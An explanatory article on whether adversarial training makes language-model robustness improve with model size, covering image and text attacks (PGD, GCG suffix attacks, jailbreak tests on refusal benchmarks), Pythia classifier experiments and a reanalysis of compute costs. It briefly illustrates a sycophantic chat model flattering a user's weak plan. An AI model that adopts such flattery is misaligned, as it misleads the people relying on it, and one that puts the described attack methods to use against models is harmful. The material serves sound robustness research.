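# Does adversarial training make robustness improve with scale?

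## What is adversarial training, and what would it mean for robustness to scale?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. An attacker can often make a model fail by deliberately making a small change to its input. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and adversarial training means generating such examples against the model as it learns and teaching it to handle them correctly. The method developed in image recognition and has since spread to language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) calls it an industry-standard way to improve robustness, meaning resistance to such attacks. As models have grown much larger, most of their abilities have improved. Whether robustness also "scales" is hard to answer, partly because the phrase covers several different claims.

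### Two attacks and their rules

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. Each pixel's colours are stored as numbers from 0 to 255. By convention, an attacker may change each number by at most 8, written as 8/255. The difference is usually hard to see, but on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, the attack reduces an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on the test photographs from 94.78% to 0.0%.

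The attack on text looks cruder. Howe and colleagues turned language models into spam filters and attacked them by adding ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of an email. One email is an automatic notice that a schedule failed to download, and its correct label is "not spam". The attack added a string that begins "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched", which a search procedure called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) had assembled to push the filter towards the wrong label.

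Neither result means much without its threat model, the stated limits on what the attacker may change and know. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, limit the attacker to valid images whose distance from the original is at most some number ε. Under the most common distance, ℓ∞, only the largest single change counts, so the attacker may alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε = 8/255. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, make the usual assumption that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights (a "white-box" attacker). In the spam attack's threat model, the attacker may add ten tokens at the end and make no other edits. Both threat models rest on the assumption that the attacker's changes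 leave the right answer the same. Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on a sample of their emails and reviews, but the assumption is less safe for images.

### How to measure robustness

Work on images mostly reports robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, an input should count only if the model classifies it correctly under every change that the threat model allows. Nobody can try every change, so in practice an input counts if the attack used fails to find one that causes an error. A weak attack therefore makes the model look more robust than it is.

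Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to deal with this. It is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings that a tester could tune badly. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent, a search that follows the model's gradients. A third, FAB, also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

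AutoAttack was proposed as a minimum test, so a defence can pass it and still be less robust than its score suggests. For this reason, the leaderboard paper, *RobustBench*, invites attacks tailored to particular defences. MeanSparse, a 2024 defence on the leaderboard, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% after attackers adapted the gradient searches to its extra component. A published robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper bound on the true figure.

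Work on language models more often reports the attack success rate, which is how often an attack causes a failure on inputs that the model handled correctly before. Howe and colleagues exclude inputs that the model already got wrong because those errors might reflect a lack of ability rather than the attack. Robust accuracy, by contrast, is measured over all inputs. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench as of April 2026 is a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones. The attack lowers its accuracy by about 20 points from 93.68%, so the attack success rate is roughly 21%, although its robust accuracy is more than 26 points below 100%.

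### The objective, and one step of training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a model's average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, inserted an attacker into that formula:

min over θ of [ average over (x, y) of ( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ) ]

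In this formula, L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a model with weights θ on an input x changed by δ, when the correct label is y. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, so "max over δ in S" gives the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on that input. The formula averages this worst-case loss over the examples in the data, and the outer "min over θ" selects the weights that make the average as low as possible. If δ is fixed at zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

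If this quantity were close to zero, the model would resist every attack within S, including attacks not yet invented. It might still fail on changes outside S.

No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). In the recipe that Bartoldson and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, each training step starts by adding a small random change to the image, within the 8/255 limit. It then runs the image through the network and works backwards to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and moves every value by 2/255 in that direction. Wherever the total change exceeds 8/255, it cuts the change back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. It takes ten such moves because the gradient is reliable only close to the current image.

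Training on attacks with fewer steps takes less compute but can fail badly. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large permitted change learned to handle that narrow family of examples but had no robustness against PGD. They also needed to show that a search of ten or twenty steps gets near the true maximum loss. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, and the final loss values were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This makes it unlikely that gradient searches routinely miss far worse examples, though it doesn't rule out rare ones.

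The network then computes its loss on the attacked image, using the correct label, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, just as it would for a clean image. This step needs justification because the worst change depends on the weights and shifts when they do. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem from optimisation, which implies that, for smooth functions, a small step against the gradient at the inner maximum also reduces the worst-case objective. Real networks are not smooth enough for the theorem, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the justification is partly empirical. The adversarial loss fell steadily in their runs. The resulting CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and RobustBench lists the paper's model at 44.04% under AutoAttack.

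The inner search takes most of the computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, one forward pass being the computation needed to run an image through the network once. A normal training iteration takes about three: one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. Each PGD step takes only two, because its backward pass computes gradients for the image but not for the weights, so ten steps take 20. They use the TRADES loss, which balances accuracy on clean images against consistency under attack, so the search also needs one pass on the clean image, making 21. The final loss adds two forward passes, one clean and one attacked, and a backward pass equivalent to four. The total is 27, or nine times the normal three. The same count for the plain objective of Mądry and colleagues is 23, a little under eight times the normal three. The multiplier is the same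 for small and large networks, so it raises the computation needed at every size but doesn't determine how that computation grows with size.

Attacks on text need a different search method because tokens are discrete and can't be shifted by 2/255 as pixel values can. GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements for single tokens in the added string, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Howe and colleagues also attack only some of the training inputs. In each round, they attack a new batch of examples with the current model as the target, add the results to a pool, and train on a mixture of the pool and clean data. The factor of nine for the image recipe doesn't apply here.

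### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts performance from model size, data or compute. Bartoldson and colleagues start from a form that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022 for language models:

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training examples, and A, B, E, a and b are fitted constants. A/N^a is the part of the loss that comes from the model being too small. It shrinks towards zero as N grows, at a rate set by the exponent a. Similarly, B/D^b is the part that comes from having too little data, and it shrinks as D grows. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large the model and dataset are.

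Suppose, for illustration, that a and b are both 0.5, the size term and the data term are both 0.4, and E is 0.5, so the loss is 1.3. Making the model four times as large halves the size term and lowers the loss to 1.1. An infinitely large model trained on the same data would still have a loss of 0.9, because the data term would still be 0.4. The loss approaches 0.5 only if both N and D grow without limit. The exponents strongly affect how quickly these terms shrink. If a were 0.1, a model ten times as large would reduce the size term by only about a fifth.

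For adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues put a loss that combines clean and attacked performance into the formula, then convert predicted losses into robust accuracies. A positive E then corresponds to a plateau in robust accuracy that the fitted curve approaches but never reaches. They estimate E from how improvements slow down across the models trained so far, so it is much less certain than a prediction for the next larger model.

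The choice of formula also limits which trends a scaling law can describe. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted accuracy = C × (FLOPs)^α, where FLOPs are the arithmetic operations used in training. This formula has no constant term, so it cannot represent a plateau. It can describe slow growth, and their fitted growth is very slow, but extending the curve far enough would give an accuracy above 100%.

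### Four things that "robustness scales" can mean

1. Size alone: larger models resist attacks better even when no training has targeted robustness.
2. Fewer examples: larger models need fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness.
3. Falling share: the cost of reaching a given level of robustness falls as a proportion of pretraining compute, the computation spent on the model's initial general training.
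4. No ceiling: with enough size, data and compute, robust accuracy can approach 100%.

Robustness can easily improve by one of these definitions and worsen by another. Imagine a language model ten times as large as another that needs half as many adversarial examples to become equally robust. It satisfies "fewer examples", and researchers would say that its sample efficiency has improved. But each example takes about ten times as much compute to generate and train on, so the total compute needed for robustness is five times as high, and compute efficiency has got worse. Howe and colleagues report that their larger classifiers had better sample efficiency but worse compute efficiency. Now suppose that both models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so that pretraining the larger one also took ten times as much compute. The compute needed for robustness has then halved as a fraction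 of pretraining compute. This satisfies "falling share", even though making the larger model robust takes more compute. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines the compute question directly, with a preregistered reanalysis of the training records that Howe and colleagues released for eight model sizes.

The example isn't evidence for or against "no ceiling", because a model family could need less and less compute to reach 80% robust accuracy and still never get past 90%.

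Whether size alone makes a model more robust depends heavily on which attack is used to test it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares chat versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of language models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The largest model was well protected against GCG, an attack that takes a lot of computation, but nearly as vulnerable as the smallest to JailBroken, an attack that takes little. Chat models have already been trained in how to respond, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it does show that one attack could support the claim that larger models are more robust while another undermines it on the same models.

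### Capability-like and motivation-like properties

How we should expect robustness to change with scale also depends on what kind of property it is. Capability-like properties, which depend on what a model is able to do, tend to improve with general scale. For example, a small language model that gets three-digit multiplication wrong lacks the skill, and larger models trained on more text tend to learn it without being deliberately taught.

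A motivation-like property depends on what a model tends to do with abilities it already has. Consider a chat model that tells users what they want to hear. It praises a weak business plan to the person who wrote it, but can list the plan's faults accurately when asked to review it as a stranger's work. More scale might make the model better at finding faults without reducing the flattery, which may change only when training targets it directly. Such a property might not improve with size alone in any model that anyone builds, yet still respond quickly to a modest amount of the right training.

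## Do larger language models gain more from adversarial training?

The main evidence comes from a group of researchers, mostly at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, whose conclusion changed between two versions of the same study. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024) concluded that larger models "respond substantially better to adversarial training". For the 2025 version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues trained much larger models on more tasks and found that large and small models benefit proportionally. Whether the two findings conflict depends on what "gaining more" means and on how robust the models were before adversarial training.

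### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the experiments use Pythia, a family of ten language models that were trained on the same text with the same procedure and differ mainly in size. Howe and colleagues turned each model into a classifier by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a smaller layer that chooses between two labels. The resulting classifiers have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The 2025 paper adds Qwen2.5 models, which are harder to compare by size because their developers have not published exactly how much text each one was trained on.

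The models perform six classification tasks. In Spam, the model decides whether an email is spam, and in IMDB, whether a film review is positive. In PasswordMatch, it decides whether a user's password is the same as the system's, and in WordLength, which of two words is longer. In Helpful and Harmless, it reads two conversations with an AI assistant and picks the one in which the assistant is more helpful or more harmless, respectively. Even without an attack, no classifier reached 75% accuracy on Helpful or Harmless, whereas classifiers of every size exceeded 85% on the other tasks. The attack success rate excludes inputs that the model already got wrong, so on Helpful and Harmless it covers fewer than three-quarters of the test examples.

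All three attacks add a string to the end of the text. RandomToken tries up to 1,280 strings of ten random tokens. GCG also adds ten tokens but uses the model's gradients to choose them. BEAST builds its string from tokens that a small language model generates, keeping the most promising candidates as it goes. It is weaker than GCG in these experiments.

### What size does without adversarial training

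As a control, Howe and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers (trained them further for a single task) on ordinary inputs only, and then attacked them with GCG. On IMDB, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On WordLength, size made no difference. On Spam, the attack success rate rose as model size increased from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

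Being better at a task doesn't seem to be enough to make a model more robust. In the appendices to *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, accuracy on clean inputs from WordLength, a task that involves comparing the lengths of words, rises from 83.6% for the smallest classifier to 97.6% for the largest. Yet in the 2025 tests, the larger models were no harder to push into a wrong answer.

Some of the irregularity is probably due to chance. Pythia's developers trained each of the ten sizes only once, with a single random seed. To measure how much robustness varies by chance, Howe and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning in 2024 from several copies of each model, saved at different points near the end of pretraining. They also varied the random starting values of the classification layer. Both changes affected robustness, and the choice of saved copy mattered more. The resulting variation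 was at least as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in size.

In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a blog post on the early results, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) suggest why a larger model can be less robust than the next size down. Training can reach many solutions that classify clean text about equally well, but only some of them also hold up under attack, and which kind a model reaches may have little to do with its size. The post offers this as an intuition, and no experiment tests it. It would also make the rise on Spam hard to interpret, though the fall on IMDB is much harder to attribute to chance. The control repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds, which can't show how much a different pretraining run would have changed the result.

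The control gives the attack the same number of search steps at every model size, but each step requires running the model. The largest classifier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the same attack takes about 1,500 times as much computation. For Pythia, the attack's computation is a constant share of pretraining compute, because every size trained on the same 300 billion tokens. When size has no effect on WordLength at a fixed number of steps, a larger model's only added protection is the extra computation needed to attack it, so an attacker with a fixed compute budget would get fewer steps against it.

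Howe and colleagues also measured what attackers gain by spending more. They fitted this line for each model:

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the compute used for the attack, and a and b are fitted constants. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that an attack succeeds. When success is rare, the formula is approximately a power law, ρ = 10^b · κ^a. If a were 0.5, for example, an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time would need four times the compute to succeed 2% of the time. The smaller a is, the less extra compute helps the attacker.

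For GCG against Pythia, the slope a generally fell as models grew on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, and it hardly changed with size on PasswordMatch and WordLength. So on Spam, a larger model could be easier to fool at a given number of attack steps, yet the attacker could gain less from each further increase in compute. With BEAST, by contrast, larger models had steeper slopes on Spam. Even for one task and one model family, whether the larger model is more robust can depend on the attack and on how long it runs.

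### A refusal task with a steadier trend

StrongREJECT is a collection of harmful requests. The model writes a reply instead of choosing a label, and the attack is meant to make it comply when it should refuse. Howe and colleagues ran the GCG attack on this task against the Instruct (chat) versions of Qwen2.5, and the larger models were steadily more robust.

Their explanation is that these chat models had already had safety training, unlike the classifiers in the control. This is a conjecture, because the study did not compare Qwen2.5 models that differ only in safety training, and StrongREJECT differs from the classification tasks in other ways. The larger models also did better on the requests before any attack, so part of their advantage under attack may come from being better at recognising what to refuse.

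*Risk Under Pressure* provides a partial check, using the same chat models and a different set of harmful requests, HarmBench. Between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, attack success fell from 99% to 73%, and the compute needed for a GCG attack rose 20-fold. But the larger model is about 15 times the size of the smaller one, and the compute needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its size. Most of the 20-fold increase therefore comes from the extra compute used in each search step, while the amount of searching rose by only about a third.

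Howe and colleagues went back to the classifiers, whose training they controlled, to test how adversarial training affects models of each size.

### The training loop

In the 2025 version, each classifier starts from the fine-tuned model used in the control. Each round adds 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trains the model on 1,000 examples drawn from both the pool and a set of 20,000 clean examples.

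The first round uses 200 attacked and 800 clean examples. By the fourth round, the mix is 800 attacked and 200 clean, and it stays there. Once the pool of attacked examples exceeds 800, the procedure favours recent examples and those on which the model has a high loss, so that training concentrates on attacks that still work.

Nearly all the computation goes into finding the attacks. GCG tests 128 candidate strings at each step, so running eight steps on 200 examples takes about 200,000 forward passes, and 64 steps take about 1.6 million. Training on 1,000 examples takes the equivalent of about 3,000 forward passes. By this rough count, the search takes 70 to 550 times as much computation as the training that uses its results. The ratio is far smaller in the image recipe, where the ten search steps take only a few times as much computation as the weight update.

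Howe and colleagues also strengthened the attack during a run, from 8 GCG steps at the start to 64 at the end. They did this because they found that a model late in training resisted an attack of fixed strength so well that the search rarely produced a useful example.

Smaller models got more rounds of adversarial training so that each size would use a similar amount of compute. The smallest classifier got 60 rounds, those of about one billion parameters got 8, and the largest got 5. This evens out compute only in the middle of the range. The largest classifier is about 1,500 times the size of the smallest and had one-twelfth as many rounds, so it still used over 100 times as much compute.

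### Fewer rounds, more computation

Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. More rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

Adversarial training needed little compute compared with pretraining. On Spam, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used one hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than adding parameters did. In the 2024 paper, a small classifier with adversarial training was more robust than a large one without it.

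Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given attack success rate, but more FLOPs. In the 2024 experiments, for example, a classifier with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds than one with 44.7 million after four, and took slightly less compute to train. The reanalysis in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* addresses how fast the required compute rises with model size.

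The kind of efficiency that matters depends on whether compute or attack examples are scarcer. For a team that generates attacks automatically, the main constraint is compute, and the smaller model gains more robustness per unit of compute, at least until its robustness stops improving. If people have to write the attacks by hand, each example is expensive whatever model it will train. Howe and colleagues note that the advantage of larger models then looks very large.

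The 2025 round counts probably overstate that advantage, though, because the attack strengthens faster in shorter runs. The number of GCG steps rises from 8 to 64 over each model's full run, which is 5 rounds for the largest classifier and 60 for the smallest. In the fifth round, the largest trains against a 64-step attack and the smallest against an attack of about 13 steps. Over the first five rounds, the attack averages about 42 steps for the largest and 11 for the smallest. Both models have seen 1,000 attacked examples by then, but the larger model's examples come from a much more thorough search.

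Differences in attack strength can't fully explain why larger models have better sample efficiency. In 2024, Howe and colleagues used a ten-step training attack for every model in every round, and larger models still became robust in fewer rounds. The largest model in those experiments had 909 million parameters. Above that size, the evidence for better sample efficiency comes from runs in which larger models faced stronger attacks earlier in training.

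### What "more" means

Suppose that each round of adversarial training halves the attack success rate against a model of any size. If a small model starts at 80% and a large one at 20%, the small model needs four rounds to get down to 5%, and the large one needs two. The large model does better when measured in rounds, but the small model gains more in percentage points, falling by 75 points compared with 15. These differences come only from the starting rates, because each round halves the rate for both models.

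So a finding that larger models need fewer rounds doesn't establish that they get more out of each round. For that, their attack success rate would have to fall proportionally faster, and their lead over small models would have to grow during training. The 2024 and 2025 versions give different answers on this point, and they also differ in design:

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Pythia classifier given adversarial training | 909 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
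| Clean training examples | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| New attacked examples per round | 200 | 200 |
| GCG steps in the training attack | 10 throughout | rising from 8 to 64 |
| Rounds | up to 30 at every size | 60 for the smallest model, 5 for the largest |
| GCG steps when testing | 10 or 30 | 64 or 128 |
| Reported pattern | larger models improve faster and end up more robust | models of all sizes improve at comparable rates |

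The 2024 results appear to show adversarial training widening the robustness gap between larger and smaller models. Howe and colleagues tested the IMDB classifiers with a 30-step attack. Without adversarial training, an attack of this strength succeeded about 100% of the time against all of them. After ten rounds of training, it still succeeded about half the time against the smaller models. The larger ones had reached that level after three rounds, and after ten the attack succeeded against them less than 20% of the time.

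However, two models may not be equally robust at the start even if the attack succeeds 100% of the time against both. The attack might need all 30 steps to fool one model and only two to fool the other. Training that makes both models harder to fool by the same amount could then push the attack's success rate well below 100% on the first model while hardly changing it on the second. The 2024 plots don't show whether the models differed in how much they learned or only in how robust they were at the start.

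They also don't settle whether larger models end up more robust. After 20 to 30 rounds the curves for different sizes had flattened out at different heights, but most of the rates were low by then. In the appendix plots of those last ten rounds, the vertical axes reach only 10% for Spam, 14% for WordLength and 1% for PasswordMatch. The validation set had 200 examples, so a rate of 1% represents two mistakes. The IMDB axis goes up to 20%, which leaves more room for a difference between sizes.

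Howe and colleagues recognised in 2024 that training every model for the same number of rounds gave larger models more compute. They wrote that showing small models couldn't catch up on the same compute budget would require training them for many more rounds. The 2025 experiments partly did this by training the smallest classifiers for up to 60 rounds, and those classifiers got below 5%.

In the 2025 plots, Howe and colleagues found that models within each family improved at similar rates, regardless of their initial robustness. Where large Pythia models began with an advantage, they kept it, but adversarial training did not increase it. This held even when the test attack was twice as long as the longest one used in training. The Qwen2.5 models differed less by size at the start, and they also improved at similar rates.

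The papers do not isolate what changed the result. One possibility is that the 2024 classifiers had to learn the task from only 2,000 clean examples while also learning to resist attacks, and doing both may have been harder for small models. The 2025 classifiers had already learned the task before adversarial training began. The longer runs for small models and the change in the training attack could also have mattered.

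The 2025 version deserves more weight than the other because it covers a much wider range of model sizes, includes a second model family, tests with stronger attacks and uses 500 validation examples instead of 200. It supports the claim that larger models need fewer rounds, with the reservation about attack strength, but not the claim that adversarial training multiplies their advantage. If the benefit is proportional, adversarial training won't give larger models an advantage on a task where they had none.

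A head start doesn't easily explain the results on Spam. Before adversarial training, attack success on this task rose with model size over much of the range, yet Howe and colleagues report that larger models still needed fewer rounds of training. This might be because larger models faced stronger attacks in their early rounds. Repeating the experiment with the same schedule of attack strength at every size would show how much of the difference those attacks explain.

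### The attacker's budget

In the conclusion of the 2025 paper, Howe and colleagues nevertheless write that adversarial training "becomes more and more effective on larger models". If this refers to how quickly attack success falls, it contradicts their own description of the plots. It makes more sense as a claim about the compute needed for attack compared with defence, which the surrounding sentences discuss. They estimated how much compute a GCG attacker must spend on one input to have a 2% chance of success, and how that amount rises as the defender spends more compute on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope of this relationship was below 1 at every model size. If it were 0.6, doubling the defence compute would raise the compute the attacker needs by only about 50%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would have more than they needed. The slope is even less favourable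 to the defender when the attack differs from the one used in training. As models get larger, however, the gap between attacker and defender narrows, and Howe and colleagues expect attack to eventually require more compute than defence if the trend continues. That would be hard to achieve, because the comparison is between attacking a single input and the whole adversarial training run, which the defender does only once. The projection also depends on a trend among classifiers of at most 11.6 billion parameters continuing at sizes that nobody has tested in this way.

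## Does the cost of a fixed level of robustness grow more slowly than the model?

Larger classifiers need fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones to become equally robust, but more compute. How fast the compute rises matters because a developer who can pay for a larger model can usually spend more on making it robust too. With a model and a robustness budget both ten times as large, the developer could easily reach the same attack success rate if that took twice the compute, but not if it took 50 times as much. The question is therefore whether the required compute grows faster or more slowly than the budget.

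### The burden exponent

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, Jeremy Canale proposes a way to measure this. The "burden" B(N) is the amount of a stated resource, such as compute or training examples, that a stated method needs to bring a model of size N from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. Canale models it as a power law:

B(N) = a · N^α

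The constant a sets the overall level of the cost, and the exponent α sets how fast the cost grows with model size. Making the model ten times as large multiplies the cost by 10^α, which is about 3 if α is 0.5, 10 if α is 1 and 32 if α is 1.5.

If the budget is proportional to N, the burden takes up a share of it proportional to N^(α−1). As models grow, this share shrinks if α is below 1, stays constant if α is 1, and grows without limit if α is above 1. If α is 1.5, a method that used 1% of the budget at one billion parameters would use all of it at ten trillion.

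The threshold is 1 only if the budget grows in proportion to N. If the budget grows as N^β, the burden's share of it shrinks only when the burden grows with an exponent below β. Every Pythia model saw the same amount of text, so β is 1 for a developer who sets aside a fixed fraction of pretraining compute. If the developer instead trains larger models on proportionally more text, pretraining compute grows as N², so β is 2 and the test is much easier to pass. For a team with a fixed amount of hardware, β is 0, and any positive exponent means that robustness eventually takes more compute than the team has.

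### Measuring the exponent on the Pythia classifiers

Howe and colleagues released records of each training run's compute and the attack success rate against the models it produced. Canale reanalysed these records after publicly registering the protocol, the analysis code and the rule for interpreting the result. Registering these before looking at the outcomes prevents an author from choosing the target or statistical method that gives the most appealing exponent. However, Canale could still have known the likely direction of the answer, because Howe and colleagues had already published plots of attack success against adversarial-training compute as a share of pretraining compute.

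The main analysis uses the Spam task and eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two random seeds at each size. It doesn't include the two largest Pythia classifiers. A run meets the target at the first tested checkpoint (saved copy of the model) where a 128-step GCG attack succeeds at most 10% of the time, provided the same is true at the next tested checkpoint. Accuracy on clean emails must stay within two points of its starting value, so a model can't qualify by becoming much less accurate. The compute total covers all adversarial training up to that first checkpoint, including the search for attacks.

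The records contain tests only every few rounds, so they don't show exactly when a run reached the target. If attack success were 14% at one test and 8% at the next, the compute needed to reach the target would lie between the amounts used by those two points. Canale kept this range for each run and fitted the straight line on logarithmic axes that made the observed ranges most likely.

### A model 340 times as large

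All 16 runs reached the target. The estimated exponent is 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78.

The largest classifier in the analysis has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest. Since 340^0.60 is about 33, it needs about 33 times as much compute to reach the target. Canale also measured how many training examples are needed, and this number falls as N^−0.42, so the largest classifier needs about a twelfth as many as the smallest. The two results are roughly consistent, because each example takes about 340 times as much compute to attack and train on, and 340 divided by 12 is about 28, close to the 33 from the compute estimate.

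Pretraining the largest classifier took 340 times as much compute as pretraining the smallest, but making it robust took only 33 times as much, up from roughly 4 × 10^16 FLOPs to 1.4 × 10^18. The compute needed for robustness therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%. This is evidence for both "fewer examples" and "falling share", as those terms were used earlier.

The exponent doesn't depend much on the target. It is 0.58 with a target of 5% attack success and 0.47 with a target of 20%. Testing with either 32 or 64 attack steps instead of 128 gives 0.50. Leaving out the parameters that convert tokens into vectors, which make up a large part of the smallest models, gives 0.45. The registered choice of target and test therefore gave one of the less favourable estimates.

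Canale repeated the analysis on the other three tasks in the released data:

| Task | Model sizes | Runs | Exponent | 95% interval | Extra compute for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| IMDB | 7 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| PasswordMatch | 8 | 33 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| WordLength | 7 | 35 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

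All four estimates are well below 1, but Canale's registered rule was stricter. It classifies a result as "scaling helps" only if the entire interval, widened to allow for eight separate analyses, lies below 0.9. The main result, on Spam, passes narrowly, with a widened interval from 0.30 to 0.89. IMDB and PasswordMatch pass by wider margins. WordLength remains undetermined because its upper limit is 0.93.

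The WordLength result is also evidence about whether larger models benefit only because they start out more robust. Before adversarial training, Howe and colleagues found no advantage for larger models on this task, although they used only a two-step GCG attack. If each round of training reduced attack success by the same proportion at every size, models that started out equally robust would need the same number of rounds, and the compute exponent would be close to 1. The estimated exponent is 0.49, which suggests that larger models got more from each round. But larger models also trained against stronger attacks in their early rounds, which could produce the same pattern.

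### How much of the result comes from the training schedule

The attack schedule is the most serious problem with the estimate. The training attack strengthened more slowly for small models, so they spent many rounds on attacks much weaker than the 128-step attack used in the test. Canale acknowledges that this plausibly inflated the small models' costs. That would make the fitted line too flat, so the true exponent would be higher than 0.60.

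The difference in examples may come entirely from the number of rounds that Howe and colleagues assigned to each model. The smallest model had a schedule 12 times as long as the largest model's and, by the fitted line, needed about 12 times as many examples. We would see exactly this if a classifier of any size became robust only once the training attack reached a certain strength, because every model would then reach the target at the same fraction of its own schedule.

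The four smallest classifiers, with 7.6 to 124 million parameters, provide a partial check because they all followed the 60-round schedule. If the schedule were the whole explanation, all four would need the same number of examples, and the compute exponent among them would be 1. Canale's estimate is 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The interval is very wide but excludes 1, so the schedule probably isn't the whole explanation. Within this 16-fold range, larger models do seem to need fewer examples under the same recipe. These results don't establish the exponent for larger models, where the number of rounds falls from 60 to 5. Canale's later experiments used one recipe at every size, but they measured how much training it took to correct other behaviour, such as sycophancy and false answers, rather than to make models resist attacks.

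Two seeds per size also leave a lot of noise. A typical run's cost differs from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8. Canale calculates that a study with eight sizes over a similar range would need to measure the cost at each size to within about 19% to estimate the exponent to within 0.1. The two seeds give exponents of 0.65 and 0.55 when analysed separately, and neither has enough data to pass the registered rule by itself.

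### Does the exponent stay below 1 for larger models?

If the exponent is 0.25 among the four smallest models and 0.60 across all eight, the cost rises faster at the larger sizes. An exponent of 0.25 means that the cost roughly doubles between 7.6 and 124 million parameters. If it rises 33-fold over the full range, it must then rise about 16-fold between 124 million and 2.6 billion, while the model grows 21-fold, which gives an exponent of about 0.9 for that part of the range. The 0.9 deserves little weight because the estimate for the four smallest models is very uncertain, but the shorter schedules of the larger models would, if anything, make it too low.

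Many of the larger Spam classifiers were easier to attack before adversarial training, so they may also have needed more rounds of it to reach 10%, even if each round worked equally well at every size.

Canale tested whether the exponent rises with model size by adding a curvature term to the fit. The term was positive but just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Other checks favour a roughly constant exponent. A line fitted without the largest model predicted that model's cost to within the expected error, and leaving out any one size gave exponents between 0.55 and 0.66.

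Fits on small models are also likely to be too optimistic in general, because they can miss a part of the cost that starts small but grows quickly. Suppose one part of the cost of robustness starts at 100 units and grows as N^0.3, perhaps because it deals with crude attacks that larger models learn to recognise quickly, while another starts at 1 unit and grows as N^1.2. When the model is 340 times as large, the total cost has risen from 101 units to about 1,670, which gives an average slope of 0.48 on logarithmic axes. By then, the faster-growing part makes up about two-thirds of the cost, and the local slope has reached 0.89. Beyond about 670 times the starting size, the cost grows faster than a budget proportional to N. Someone who measured only the first 340-fold increase would expect robustness to take a shrinking share of that budget, but the share would start to rise before the model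 had doubled in size again.

Canale proves that this always happens when a cost is a sum of power laws with positive coefficients and different exponents. The local exponent rises with size, and a line fitted to smaller models underestimates the cost of every larger one. The proof doesn't show that the cost of robustness is such a sum. If some part of the cost levelled off or disappeared in large models, the line could overestimate the cost instead.

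The burden excludes the compute used for testing. A 128-step attack on 500 emails takes up to 64,000 search steps, while the largest classifier's entire adversarial training, at 200 emails per round for five rounds, takes only about 42,000. A developer must run at least one such test to know that a model has reached the target, and Canale's measure requires two in a row. The compute needed for a fixed number of steps on a fixed number of emails is proportional to model size, so testing has an exponent of 1. If testing were included, the total burden would look closer to proportional to model size, and its ratio to pretraining compute would fall more slowly and eventually level off.

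### What the exponent applies to

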